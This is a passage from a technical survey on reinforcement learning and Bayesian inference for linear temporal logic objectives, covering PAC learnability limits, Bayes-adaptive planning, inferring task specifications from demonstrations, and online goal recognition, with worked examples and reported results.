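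The parity scheme can make learning extremely slow. With r = 0.01 and seven numbers, for example, the weakest discount factor is 1 − 10⁻¹⁴. The 2021 method therefore starts with one number and adds others only when the play keeps visiting states that need them. On one grid where an opponent could deflect the robot's moves, the version without this refinement needed at least 100 million steps, and an older method from another group had not converged after a billion. The refined version learned much faster. It also trained a simulated robot arm to touch two targets repeatedly while avoiding an obstacle placed by an opponent, with near-optimal results after about 1.4 million steps. Bozkurt and colleagues counted an episode as satisfying the formula if the arm touched each target at least five times in the last 100 steps without hitting the obstacle. This is a reasonable substitute for touching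 each target infinitely often, but it is not equivalent.

### Why no fixed number of trials is enough

A learning algorithm for LTL is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if after N trials, with probability at least 1 − δ, its strategy satisfies the formula with a probability within ε of the best possible, where N depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Efficient algorithms provide the corresponding guarantee for discounted rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that for LTL the guarantee exists only for formulas whose truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps, which excludes both ◇a and □¬b.

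Two nearly identical worlds suffice to prove it for ◇a. In both, a robot is in a room with two levers. In world 1, each pull of the left lever opens a door to a with probability p, and each pull of the right lever opens a trapdoor with probability p. In world 2, the levers are swapped. If nothing opens, the robot can pull again. The robot reaches a with probability 1 if it keeps pulling the correct lever, however small p is, and never reaches a if it keeps pulling the wrong one.

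1. As long as no pull has had any effect, the robot's evidence is the same in both worlds.
2. No strategy reaches a with probability above one half in both worlds, because any sequence of pulls that opens the door in one opens the trapdoor in the other. If ε is below one half, a learner with no evidence therefore picks a bad strategy with probability at least one half in at least one of the worlds.
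3. All N trial pulls fail to have any effect with probability (1 − p)ᴺ.
4. In that world the learner's probability of failure is therefore at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping this at or below δ requires N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the bound is 22 pulls if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no N is large enough for every world.

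The lever example also proves the result for "never fall through the trapdoor". For any other formula that no fixed number of steps can settle, some endless loop makes the formula true or false, and leaving the loop in a certain way would reverse the answer, however many rounds had passed. Yang and colleagues relabel the room and its two exits accordingly, and the same argument applies.

Alur and colleagues independently reached the result for safety properties by showing a lack of robustness. A small error in the estimated probabilities changes a discounted total only slightly, but it can change the probability of □¬h from 1 to 0. Suppose an agent can wait in either of two places, one safe and the other with a one-in-a-billion risk of h per step. Only the first satisfies □¬h, but a million trials would almost certainly reveal no difference.

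Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on the two-lever problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. For every p, the chance of learning a near-optimal strategy rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. A user who doesn't know p can't tell how likely it is that a given training run has learned a near-optimal strategy.

Learning may still work in ordinary cases despite this result. Much of the difficulty comes from LTL's unlimited horizon, over which a risk of one in a billion per step is as bad as certain failure. Few robots operate for a billion steps, so a designer could reasonably regard the two waiting places as equally good.

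### Formulas and assumptions that restore a bound

A deadline removes the problem. If the robot has to reach a within 20 steps and p is one in a million, even the best strategy succeeds with a probability of only 0.002%, so every strategy is nearly optimal. If p is large enough for the choice of lever to matter, the robot can learn which lever is which from a moderate number of trials. This is why any formula with a fixed horizon, such as a ∧ ◯a or "reach a within 20 steps", has a PAC guarantee.

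*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows that computable continuity is a more general sufficient condition for PAC-learnability. An objective is continuous if a long enough beginning of a trace determines its value to any desired accuracy, and computably continuous if an algorithm can work out how long that beginning has to be. Discounted reward is computably continuous. For example, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, rewards after the first 100 steps add less than 0.0003 to the total. The truth value of ◇a isn't continuous, since it can change from 0 to 1 after any delay.

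The other way to get a bound is to assume something about the world. Palasamudram and colleagues list three quantities that earlier work had used:

- the smallest non-zero transition probability
- the mixing time, roughly how long behaviour takes to settle into its long-run pattern
- the expected conditional distance, roughly how many steps the successful runs take to reach the target.

A learner that knows a lower limit on the transition probabilities can decide when to stop looking for an exit from a loop. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the chance of missing a given exit in 459 tries of the action that can lead to it is below 1%. Without such a limit, a rare exit could still exist however many tries have failed to find one.

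Designers rarely know this limit, so the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues tries smaller and smaller values. In stage k it assumes that no transition probability is below 1/2ᵏ and runs enough simulations to find a strategy within 1/2ᵏ of the optimum, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the assumption is true and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best strategies and the next best, so any strategy within that error is optimal. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on the algorithm produces only optimal strategies.

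However, the user doesn't know which stage that is. The paper gives a worst-case formula for the gap, but for ten states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the guaranteed gap is only about 10⁻⁵⁸, and the permitted error doesn't shrink to that size until around stage 193. On nine standard benchmarks, the strategies stopped improving much earlier, at a median of stage 2. On one of them, a model of philosophers sharing forks, the algorithm found the best strategy long before it could certify it, because the upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16.

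Yang and colleagues mention the more modest option of running for a fixed time and returning whatever bound the data support. The bound may be the trivial one, that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

### Estimating probabilities with a prior

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior over the unknown probabilities, which gives it an estimate at every stage. Suppose the agent has seen nine successes in ten attempts to cross at v1. A uniform prior treats every success probability θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior density proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ). Its mean, (9 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 10/12, or about 0.83, is the probability that the next crossing succeeds. This is below the observed rate of 0.9 because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra success and one extra failure. The posterior also shows how uncertain the estimate is, with an 11% probability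 that θ is below 0.7.

This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns guarantees that hold in every possible world, because a Bayesian probability is an average over worlds, weighted by the prior. If the prior matches how often different worlds occur, events with a posterior probability of 90% happen 90% of the time. In a world that the prior made unlikely, the estimates can be badly wrong until enough data come in. If a possibility has a prior probability of zero, no amount of data can raise it.

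Over an unlimited horizon, the answer can depend almost entirely on the prior. Suppose an agent has waited on a kerb for 100 steps without an accident, and a designer asks how probable □¬h is if it keeps waiting. With a uniform prior on the risk per step, the probability of surviving n more steps is 101/(101 + n). This is 50% for 100 steps, 1% for 10,000 steps and 0 in the limit, so □¬h has probability 0. Another designer might put half of the prior on the hypothesis that the kerb is perfectly safe and spread the other half uniformly. After the same 100 steps, the posterior for perfect safety is 101/102, so □¬h is about 99% probable. After more safe steps, the first designer's estimate would still be 0, while the second's would be closer to 100%.

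### Planning with beliefs

An agent that learns as it acts should consider what it may learn from each action. A Bayes-adaptive MDP accounts for this by including the agent's belief in the state. Each state, called a hyperstate, is a pair (s, b) of a world state s and the current posterior b. The probability of moving to s′ is the average of P(s, α, s′) over b, and Bayes' rule gives the next belief. The result is an MDP with known probabilities but infinitely many states. Its best strategy is called "Bayes-optimal".

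Such a strategy can differ from always taking the action with the best current estimate. Suppose the agent has to cross twice without a collision and can choose between the road, where its estimated probability of success is 10/12, and another route, where the probability is known to be 0.835. For a single crossing, the other route is slightly better. Using it twice succeeds with probability 0.835² ≈ 0.697. But a first success on the road raises the road's estimate to 11/13, so using the road twice succeeds with probability 10/12 × 11/13 ≈ 0.705. The Bayes-optimal strategy therefore takes the road both times.

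Hau and Abate combine this with LTL by adding the automaton's state q, so that the planner works on triples (s, b, q). There are far too many triples to solve the problem exactly, so before each move the planner runs a tree search:

1. It draws one complete set of transition probabilities from the current posterior.
2. It simulates a run in that world, favouring actions with a high average return so far and actions that it has seldom tried. The world state, the belief and the automaton's state all change as the run proceeds.
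3. When the run reaches a point that the search has not visited before, the planner estimates its value from what it has already learned. If the automaton has entered a group of states in which it can never accept, the value is 0.
4. It uses the outcome to update the averages along the path.

After a set number of simulated runs, the agent takes the action with the highest average, observes what happens in the real environment, updates its belief and searches again. In environments with finitely many states, the belief comes from counts of observed transitions, as in the crossing example but with more than two outcomes. In continuous environments, the belief assigns a probability to each of several neural networks, which are different models of how the environment works. If none of the networks is accurate, Bayes' rule can only shift probability toward the least inaccurate one.

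Rewards given only when the automaton accepts provide little guidance for the search, so Hau and Abate add smaller rewards for reaching new automaton states on the way to acceptance. They use a standard formula that leaves the optimal strategies unchanged. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) also uses the automaton to guide exploration, but puts the Bayesian prior on the automaton's own transitions and uses it to estimate how promising each automaton state is.

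The guarantee is weak because the unchanged optimal strategies are those of the underlying reward. Hau and Abate give a fixed reward for each accepting set and discount every step. According to Alur and colleagues, this type of scheme doesn't always lead to the strategy most likely to satisfy the formula. Hau and Abate's method also only approximates the Bayes-optimal strategy, so the support for it comes mainly from experiments.

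### Results on a slippery grid and a balancing pole

Hau and Abate compared their planner with an otherwise similar method that learns without a prior or a model of the world. Four tasks took place on a 10 × 10 grid where moves sometimes slip, and two involved balancing a pole on a cart. The last column shows how many training episodes each method needed before its performance levelled off.

| Task | Measure | Bayesian planner | Baseline | Episodes, planner / baseline |
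|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach one target | runs that succeed | 99.3% | 98.1% | 200 / 200 |
| reach two targets in order, avoiding danger | runs that succeed | 99.4% | 96.8% | 75 / 125 |
| reach three targets in order | runs that succeed | 99.8% | 99.5% | 75 / 125 |
| visit two targets again and again | rounds completed | 4.54 | 3.94 | 300 / 400 |
| keep the pole up, avoiding unsafe zones | accepting visits, at most 200 | 200 | 200 | 180 / 250 |
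| the same, and visit a position again and again | runs that succeed | 100% | 100% | 160 / 220 |

The planner's main advantage is speed, as it needed between 25% and 40% fewer episodes on five of the six tasks. The final success rates differ much less, and for the one-target and three-target tasks the differences are within the spread between runs. The last task includes a recurrence requirement, which no finite test can confirm, so its 100% success rate describes only behaviour during the test episodes.

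Hau and Abate found larger effects in ablations, where they removed one part of the method at a time. On the task with three targets, the full planner succeeded in 99.81% of runs. A classical tree search, which doesn't track the automaton's state and so can't determine which target comes next, succeeded in 7.84% after the same amount of training. On the task of visiting two targets repeatedly, the classical search completed an average of 0.08 rounds, compared with 4.54 for the full planner. Removing the extra rewards for progress cut the success rate on the three-target task to 5.67% after 75 episodes, although that version caught up after about 175.

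A learned model can also make training less dangerous. In another experiment, on the task with two targets and a danger zone, the planner checked its preferred action before taking it. If the model's predicted probability of stepping into danger was too high, the agent took the second-best action instead. Over 40 episodes, this reduced the average number of violations by about 13%, from 21.5 to 18.7, though the difference is only about as large as the spread between runs. In the first 10 episodes, the check did not reduce violations (8.2 against 8.1). It depends on what the model has already learned, so it can't prevent the early violations from which the agent learns where the danger is.

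## Inferring a task from demonstrations

Many people who couldn't write an LTL formula can show a robot how to do a task. If a program can infer which formula their demonstrations were meant to satisfy, a planner can find a strategy for that formula, even in environments the demonstrators never saw.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the better-known alternative, infers a reward function from demonstrations. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) learned a reward from demonstrations of reaching a charging tile without touching lava. An agent that maximised this reward did the task correctly, but when they removed one charging tile, the same reward led the agent through the lava to another. The formula "reach a charger and never touch lava" would have described the same task on both maps.

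### Why fitting the demonstrations isn't enough

The formula "true" fits every demonstration of every task, so a learner needs a reason to prefer a formula that excludes some behaviors. Suppose a robot watches people put a plate and a bowl on a table, and the plate always goes first. The robot considers two hypotheses, "true", which allows either order and has a prior of 0.9, and ¬bowl U plate, which requires the plate first and has a prior of 0.1.

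If the likelihood depends only on whether a demonstration satisfies the formula, it is the same under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 in favour of "true" however many demonstrations the robot sees.

Suppose instead that people choose at random among the orders that the formula allows. Under "true", the plate goes first half the time, and under ¬bowl U plate it always does. Each demonstration then doubles the odds of the stricter formula. After four demonstrations the odds are 16 to 9, a posterior of 64%, and after ten they are 1,024 to 9, or over 99%. This preference for the most restrictive hypothesis that fits the data is known as the size principle. The inference depends on people varying the order when they are free to, because someone who puts the plate first out of habit produces the same data.

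### Templates, priors and a likelihood

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, turned this idea into a working system. The user supplies the atomic propositions, a way to evaluate them, and lists of candidate conditions and subtasks. Every hypothesis is a conjunction of clauses from three templates, which come from the catalogue of specification patterns:

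- **Always:** □c, such as "the wrists stay clear of the centrepiece".
- **Eventually:** n → ◇d, such as "if the meal needs a bowl, the bowl ends up in place".
- **Ordering:** n₁ → (¬d₂ U d₁), such as "if the meal needs a plate, the bowl isn't in place until the plate is".

The meal's requirements stay fixed throughout a demonstration, so these clauses don't need a □. Learning the formula then means choosing which clauses to include.

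The prior includes each candidate condition and each subtask independently with probability 0.8. For the orderings, Shah and colleagues tried three priors:

- The *single chain* puts all the subtasks in one fixed order, with every order equally likely.
- *Sets of chains* shuffles the subtasks and cuts the sequence after each one with probability 0.3. Order matters within a piece but not between pieces. With three subtasks, there is a 49% chance of one complete chain and a 9% chance of no ordering at all.
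- The *forest* arranges subtasks in trees. Each subtask must precede everything below it, while separate branches can go in any order.

The likelihood applies the size principle without any model of the world. A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses, and only one makes the whole formula true. Shah and colleagues treat the combinations as equally likely, so a demonstration that satisfies the formula gets a weight of 2ᴺ. One that violates it gets a small weight instead of zero, since people make mistakes. They chose the small weight so that one violation cancels the evidence from four successes.

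There are far too many formulas to check one by one, so the program takes 10,000 samples using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each formula roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

### Results on synthetic tasks and a dinner table

In the synthetic tests, an agent visited points on a map while avoiding five threats, whose positions changed at random between demonstrations. One task had five points, three of which the agent had to visit in a fixed order. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable under both the sets-of-chains prior and the forest prior. On a simpler task with four points, Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that did not depend on the number of clauses. As in the plate-and-bowl calculation, it favoured simple formulas that placed few constraints on the agent. Inference took about 10 minutes with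 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

The real task was to set a table with up to eight pieces while keeping the wrists away from a centrepiece. The large plate had to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. Six people gave 71 motion-captured demonstrations. With the sets-of-chains prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. The forest prior added orderings that nobody had intended. Even with all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula required placing the fork before the spoon, which had happened in 67 of them. If one violation cancels four successes, the four exceptions cancel only 16 of the 67, which would explain why the formula still included this ordering.

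### Adding failed examples

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to demonstrations labelled acceptable or unacceptable. An unacceptable demonstration counts heavily against any formula it satisfies, including "true", but does little to distinguish among the formulas it violates. A formula with N clauses can fail in 2ᴺ − 1 of the 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses, so an unacceptable demonstration that violates it gets a weight of 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1). This weight is 2 for one clause and about 1.001 for ten.

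They tested this version on 24 simulated air-combat exercises, in which an expert had judged whether the pilots achieved each of three objectives. They used the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With the sets-of-chains prior, the learned formulas scored 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on exercises held out from training. Recurrent neural networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48, because they just predicted the most common outcome.

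A formula that classifies well can still be a bad goal. For the objective of losing no more than 25% of friendly aircraft, the learned formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. Neither has anything to do with the objective, but both usually happened in the exercises that met it. An agent planning to satisfy this formula would have to attack, even though the objective was only to limit its own side's losses.

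### Formulas that separate two sets of plans

*Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim, Muise and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that takes two sets of plans and returns a list of formulas that the first set satisfies and the second violates. A formula's likelihood is multiplied by 0.99 for each plan it classifies correctly and by 0.01 for each plan it misclassifies. The second set is essential because it counts against trivial formulas such as "true", which every plan satisfies. Each plan in that set lowers the likelihood of "true" by a factor of 99 relative to a formula that classifies the plan correctly. The prior multiplies a formula's probability by 0.7 for each extra clause, which favors short explanations.

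Kim and colleagues tested the Bayesian method on 18 problems from six standard planning domains, with 20 hidden formulas for each. The formulas it found classified between 94% and 100% of the plans correctly on average, and each search took under five seconds. An exact method, which looks for the shortest formula that perfectly separates the two sets of plans, exceeded its five-minute limit in 202 of the 360 cases. When the researchers swapped a quarter of the plans between the sets, the Bayesian method's formulas still classified over 90% of the original plans correctly on average. The exact method found no formula once they had swapped 10%.

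The method fails when describing the difference between good and bad plans takes more than one kind of clause, because all the clauses in a formula must come from the same template. On the air-combat data, it found ten formulas with an accuracy of 96%, but not the expert's formula, which mixed templates. The output can also leave out part of the goal. For example, if the good and bad plans all avoid collisions, "never collide" doesn't separate them and won't appear.

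*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) takes the formula as given and explains why a particular trace satisfies or violates it. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of observations that guarantees the verdict whatever the other observations are. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of observations that would reverse the verdict if changed. For example, if the corridor path 2, 1, 0 is a complete run and the formula is ◇a ∧ □¬b, the abductive explanation consists of a being true at step 2 and b being false at all three steps. Each of these four observations is also a contrastive explanation on its own. Someone checking a learned formula could use such explanations to see which parts of a demonstration its verdict depends on.

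### Counting violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use only positive examples but require a complete model of the world as an MDP. They define a formula's violation cost on a trace as the smallest discounted number of steps that must be deleted to make the formula true, so later steps count less. If p fails only at step 3 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, □p has a violation cost of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A formula explains the demonstrations well if its violation cost is far lower on them than on the behavior of an agent acting at random. The formula "true" has zero violation cost in both cases, so it explains nothing. The output is a set of formulas, each with a different trade-off between explanatory power and length.

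An inference method can score a candidate formula on what happened, using the states visited, or on what the demonstrator was trying to do, using the actions chosen. In one test, the goal was □good ("always good"), but the action "try" led to a good state only 1% of the time. The demonstrator always tried, but reached the good state once in three runs of ten steps. Scoring by states usually led to "always false" and found □good in only 2 of 20 searches, while scoring by actions found it in all 20.

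In the other test, a robot had to keep vacuuming until the room was clean, but it had to stop to recharge its battery. All 20 searches returned □◇clean ("the room is clean again and again") instead of the true formula, because it was shorter and scored better. The room was never clean during the ten-step demonstrations, so this formula is a guess about what the robot would have done later. With the action-based score, each search took about nine hours for a world of only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the method intractable for much larger worlds.

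### Maximum entropy

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues allow for demonstrators who sometimes fail. The input is a set of traces of fixed length, a model of the world and a list of candidate formulas, and the output is the most probable candidate. Let s be the demonstrator's rate of success at satisfying φ, and r the rate at which uniformly random actions would satisfy it. Many distributions over traces have the success rate s. The method picks the one with maximum entropy, which adds as little as possible to what the world model and s already imply:

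- P(trace | φ) = P_random(trace) × s/r if the trace satisfies φ
- P(trace | φ) = P_random(trace) × (1 − s)/(1 − r) if it doesn't.

Demonstrations support a formula only if they satisfy it more often than random actions would. Suppose nine of ten demonstrations satisfy a formula, so that s is 0.9. If random actions would satisfy it 10% of the time, each success multiplies its likelihood relative to "true" by 9, and the failure divides it by 9. The resulting ratio is 9⁸, or about 43 million. If random actions would satisfy it 80% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.4.

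In *Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022) describes this model as a generalisation of the size principle. With s = 1 and r = 1/2ᴺ, the factor for a success is 2ᴺ, the same as in Shah and colleagues' likelihood. Shah and colleagues in effect assume that each clause halves the chance of succeeding at random, while Vazquez-Chanlatte calculates that chance from the world model. In *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge*, Xu, Ornik and colleagues (2018) use the same kind of comparison to decide which patterns in data are worth reporting. They prefer formulas that would surprise someone with a given prior, so their method doesn't favour the trivial formula "true".

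The 2017 model's two main weaknesses are that it needs a list of candidates and that it treats lucky outcomes as if the demonstrator had chosen them, which matters when chance plays a large role. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) addresses the second weakness by using a version of entropy in which an action can't depend on chance events that haven't happened yet. The obvious way to compute this takes time exponential in the length of a demonstration, but the paper's algorithm takes polynomial time.

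Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, do without the list and learn an automaton from one or two demonstrations. In their example, an agent slips into water on its way to a charger and then makes a detour to a drying tile. The learner already knows that the agent must reach a charger and avoid lava, but this doesn't explain the detour. The search repeats three steps:

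1. It proposes a small automaton that agrees with a set of labelled example paths, which is empty at first.
2. It computes how improbable the demonstration would be if that automaton were the task, and finds a path whose relabelling would make it less so. Here, the direct path from the water to the charger should count as a failure.
3. It adds that path, with its new label, to the examples.

The resulting automaton requires the agent to dry off between entering water and reaching the charger. The demonstration needs no label and may be incomplete. The search is approximate, so it may miss the best explanation.

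### Safety conditions that no demonstration tested

Suppose people demonstrate a kitchen task 70 times and never touch the stove. This is evidence for the rule □¬stove (never touch the stove) only to the extent that people without the rule would have touched it. If 80% of them would take a shortcut that involves touching the stove, each demonstration that goes the long way round multiplies the odds of the rule by 1/0.2 = 5, and three multiply them by 125. If the task never brings anyone near the stove, the multiplier is 1, and any number of demonstrations leaves the odds unchanged.

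The two likelihoods give very different results in this case. Suppose random actions would touch the stove in 1% of runs. Under the maximum-entropy model with s = 1, 70 demonstrations multiply the odds of the rule by (1/0.99)⁷⁰, or about 2. If random actions never touch the stove, the rule scores the same as "true". Shah and colleagues' likelihood doubles the odds with each demonstration, whether or not the stove was ever within reach, so 70 demonstrations multiply them by 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹. The doubling comes from counting clauses, so this factor overstates the evidence for the rule.

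A learner that keeps every listed condition that no demonstration broke will often be safer than one that drops the untested conditions. But it will also keep unnecessary rules like "fork before spoon", and it can't keep a condition that nobody listed. Negative examples would show which conditions are part of the task, but for many safety conditions, someone would have to cause an accident or simulate one to produce them.

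It is more reliable to write the important prohibitions by hand and learn only the rest of the task. Formulas make this easy, because a planner that satisfies φ ∧ □¬stove satisfies both the learned formula φ and the prohibition □¬stove. Adding a penalty for the stove to a learned reward provides no guarantee unless the size of the penalty is chosen correctly.

### Acting on several possible formulas

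Demonstrations usually leave several formulas plausible, and the robot still has to act. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, compare four ways to choose:

- *Most likely*: satisfy the single most probable formula.
- *Maximum coverage*: satisfy as many of the formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- *Minimum regret*: add the probabilities of the formulas satisfied, subtract those of the formulas violated, and maximise the result. This is the same as maximising the probability of satisfying the true formula.
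- *Chance constrained*: keep the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, drop the others, and apply minimum regret to what is left.

Suppose a robot can visit any of three stations. The first two rows of the table use examples from the paper, and the third is the second with different probabilities. The last column uses δ = 0.3.

| Possible goals and their probabilities | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained |
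|---|---|---|---|---|
| visit 1 (0.40); visit 2 (0.25); visit 3 (0.35) | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| visit 1, never 3 (0.05); visit 2, never 3 (0.15); visit 3 (0.80) | 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| visit 1, never 3 (0.25); visit 2, never 3 (0.30); visit 3 (0.45) | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 |

In the third row, visiting stations 1 and 2 scores 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 under minimum regret, while visiting station 3 scores −0.10. The chance-constrained planner drops the first goal, since the other two have a total probability of 0.75. It then compares 0.45 with 0.30 and goes to station 3.

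None of the criteria accounts for how bad a violation would be. In the second row, station 3 has a 20% probability of being forbidden, yet the robot goes there under three of the four criteria. That may be reasonable if the rule is about table manners, but not if station 3 is a hot stove. The chance-constrained criterion discards improbable formulas, which may be the only ones that include a prohibition the demonstrations hardly tested.

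To plan for several formulas at once, Shah and colleagues track what remains of each one after every step, as the function af does for a single formula. They applied this to the dinner table, using the posterior from 30 demonstrations, which contained 25 formulas. The true formula was only the fourth most probable. The planner had to track 3,025 combinations of remaining formulas, which, multiplied by the 256 possible states of the dinner table, gave 774,400 states. The results table covers 20,000 simulated runs for each criterion tested.

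| Criterion | Formulas used | Runs that broke the true ordering | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints, so a robot that relied on it violated that constraint about half the time. In 20 runs on a real robot arm, it did so 8 times, but it never did so under the other criteria. With δ = 0.3, the planner dropped the true formula and still made few mistakes, presumably because at least one of the three formulas it kept contained the missing constraint. Using more formulas reduced the errors but also made the robot less flexible. Under minimum regret, it used fewer than a third of the 6,720 correct orders for the eight pieces.

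## Inferring another agent's goal while it acts

A robot that shares a room with a moving person has to guess after a few steps where the person is going, and revise the guess after each new step. Researchers call this goal recognition or intent inference, where the intent is the formula that the agent is trying to satisfy. It differs from learning a task from demonstrations, where the learner can wait until the demonstrations are over.

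The 2021 monitor by Yoon and Sankaranarayanan is given a map of the environment but not the agent's goal. It assigns a probability to each candidate formula for that goal, updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule whenever the agent moves, and uses them to predict the agent's position several steps ahead.

### From a step to a probability

Every candidate goal φ has the form "reach all of these regions and avoid all of those". Let C(c, φ) be the minimum cost of a path from cell c that satisfies φ, computed in the product of the map and the automaton. If moving from x to a neighbouring cell c costs ω(x, c), then the minimum cost of completing the task through c is ω(x, c) + C(c, φ).

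If the monitor assumed that agents always take the cheapest way, a single detour would rule out the true goal. It assumes noisy rationality instead, which means that cheaper moves are more probable but not certain:

P(c | x, φ) = exp(−β(ω(x, c) + C(c, φ))) / Σ exp(−β(ω(x, c′) + C(c′, φ))), summing over all neighbours c′ of x.

With β = 0, all moves are equally likely whatever the goal. As β grows, the probability of the lowest-cost move approaches 1. A move into a forbidden region has infinite cost, so its probability is 0.

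In the five-cell corridor used earlier, a is in cell 0, b is in cell 4 and the robot is in cell 2. The hypotheses are ◇a and ◇b, with a prior of one half each, and β = 1. Under ◇a, going left costs 2 (one move to cell 1 and another to cell 0), while going right costs 4. The probability of a step left is therefore e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 0.881. Under ◇b the two costs are swapped, so the probability is 0.119. A step left multiplies the odds for ◇a by 0.881/0.119 = e², or about 7.39, and a second step left multiplies them by e² again.

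| Robot's move | Probability under ◇a | Probability under ◇b | Odds for ◇a | Posterior for ◇a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | – | 1 | 0.500 |
| cell 2 to cell 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 7.39 | 0.881 |
| cell 1 to cell 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 54.6 | 0.982 |

These two steps are no evidence of whether the robot is also avoiding b, because each move from cells 2 and 1 has the same probability under ◇a as under ◇a ∧ □¬b. The probabilities differ only in cell 3, next to b, where a step left has probability 0.881 under the first formula and 1 under the second. Seeing that step would multiply the odds that the robot is avoiding b by only 1.14.

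### Changes of mind

People change their minds on the way, so after each update the monitor mixes the posterior with a uniform distribution over the n hypotheses:

new prior for φ = (1 − ε) × posterior for φ + ε/n.

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan set ε to 0.3. In the corridor, this makes the probability of ◇a 0.767 instead of 0.881 after the first step, and 0.960 instead of 0.982 after the second.

Mixing matters more on longer paths. Suppose the same two goals are at the ends of a very long corridor. Without mixing, ten steps left produce odds of e²⁰ for ◇a, and it takes ten steps right to make the odds even again. With ε = 0.3, no number of steps left raises the posterior for ◇a above about 97%, and one step right lowers it to 40%. The monitor therefore detects a change of goal almost at once. It also raises false alarms, because at β = 1 a robot whose goal hasn't changed still steps away from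 it 12% of the time.

To predict future positions, the program simulates many runs from the current cell. At every simulated step, it mixes the belief with the uniform distribution again, draws a formula from the result, and draws a move using the probabilities for that formula. The simulated agent can therefore change goals at each step. In the corridor, with equal belief in ◇a and ◇b, half of the simulated runs are back in cell 2 after two steps. A robot that kept one goal would be back there only 21% of the time and would usually be at one of the ends. The repeated mixing also reduces the weight of the monitor's inferred belief, which falls to 0.7¹⁰, less than 3%, by the tenth simulated step. The rest is uniform.

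### Tests on simulated maps and people

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan tested the monitor on simulated and human paths. For the simulated paths, they placed three or five regions at random on square grids with sides of 20, 50 or 100 cells, made some regions targets and the others obstacles, and used a standard motion planner to find a route that was good but not always the shortest. The human paths came from THÖR, a public dataset of people walking between goals in a room of 8.4 by 18.8 metres with an obstacle in the middle. They tested the monitor on 277 randomly chosen segments of these paths, using a 50 × 50 grid.

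The monitor gave useful predictions ten steps ahead nearly 70% of the time. Accuracy was higher at five steps and lower at fifteen, and it fell as more regions added more hypotheses. The monitor did about as well on people as on simulated robots, which is some evidence that noisy rationality describes how people walk across a room.

The 70% figure comes from a lenient test. A prediction counted as correct if the monitor gave the agent's true cell a probability of at least 0.01, and up to 100 cells can meet that threshold at once. With 300 simulated runs, the number used in the timing tests, a prediction counts as correct if just three runs end in the right cell. A robot could use such a prediction to avoid every cell where the person might be, but the figure doesn't mean that 70% of the predictions singled out the person's future cell.

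In these tests, every hypothesis made each region either a target or forbidden. With five regions, that gives 2⁵ = 32 formulas, none of which describes an agent that doesn't care about a particular region.

On a laptop, updating 32 hypotheses took 0.16 seconds on the smallest map and 2.13 seconds on the largest. Simulating 300 runs took another 0.28 seconds for five steps and 0.81 for fifteen. The agent's speed determines whether this is fast enough. The update took 0.56 seconds on the 50 × 50 map, which is longer than a person at normal walking pace takes to cross one cell of the THÖR grid. If the map doesn't change, however, a program can compute the costs once and look them up later.

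### Missions with several stages

The 2021 monitor always computes the cost from the automaton's initial state, so it ignores any progress the agent has already made. Suppose the corridor robot's intent is ◇a ∧ ◇b and it has already visited a in cell 0. When it returns to cell 1, only b is left, so the probability that it continues right should be 0.88. But the monitor computes the cost of visiting both ends from cell 1, which is lower if the robot turns back to a, so it gives the step right a probability of only 0.12. That step then counts as evidence against the robot's true intent and in favour of ◇b, so in practice the monitor recognises the robot's current subgoal rather than its whole goal.

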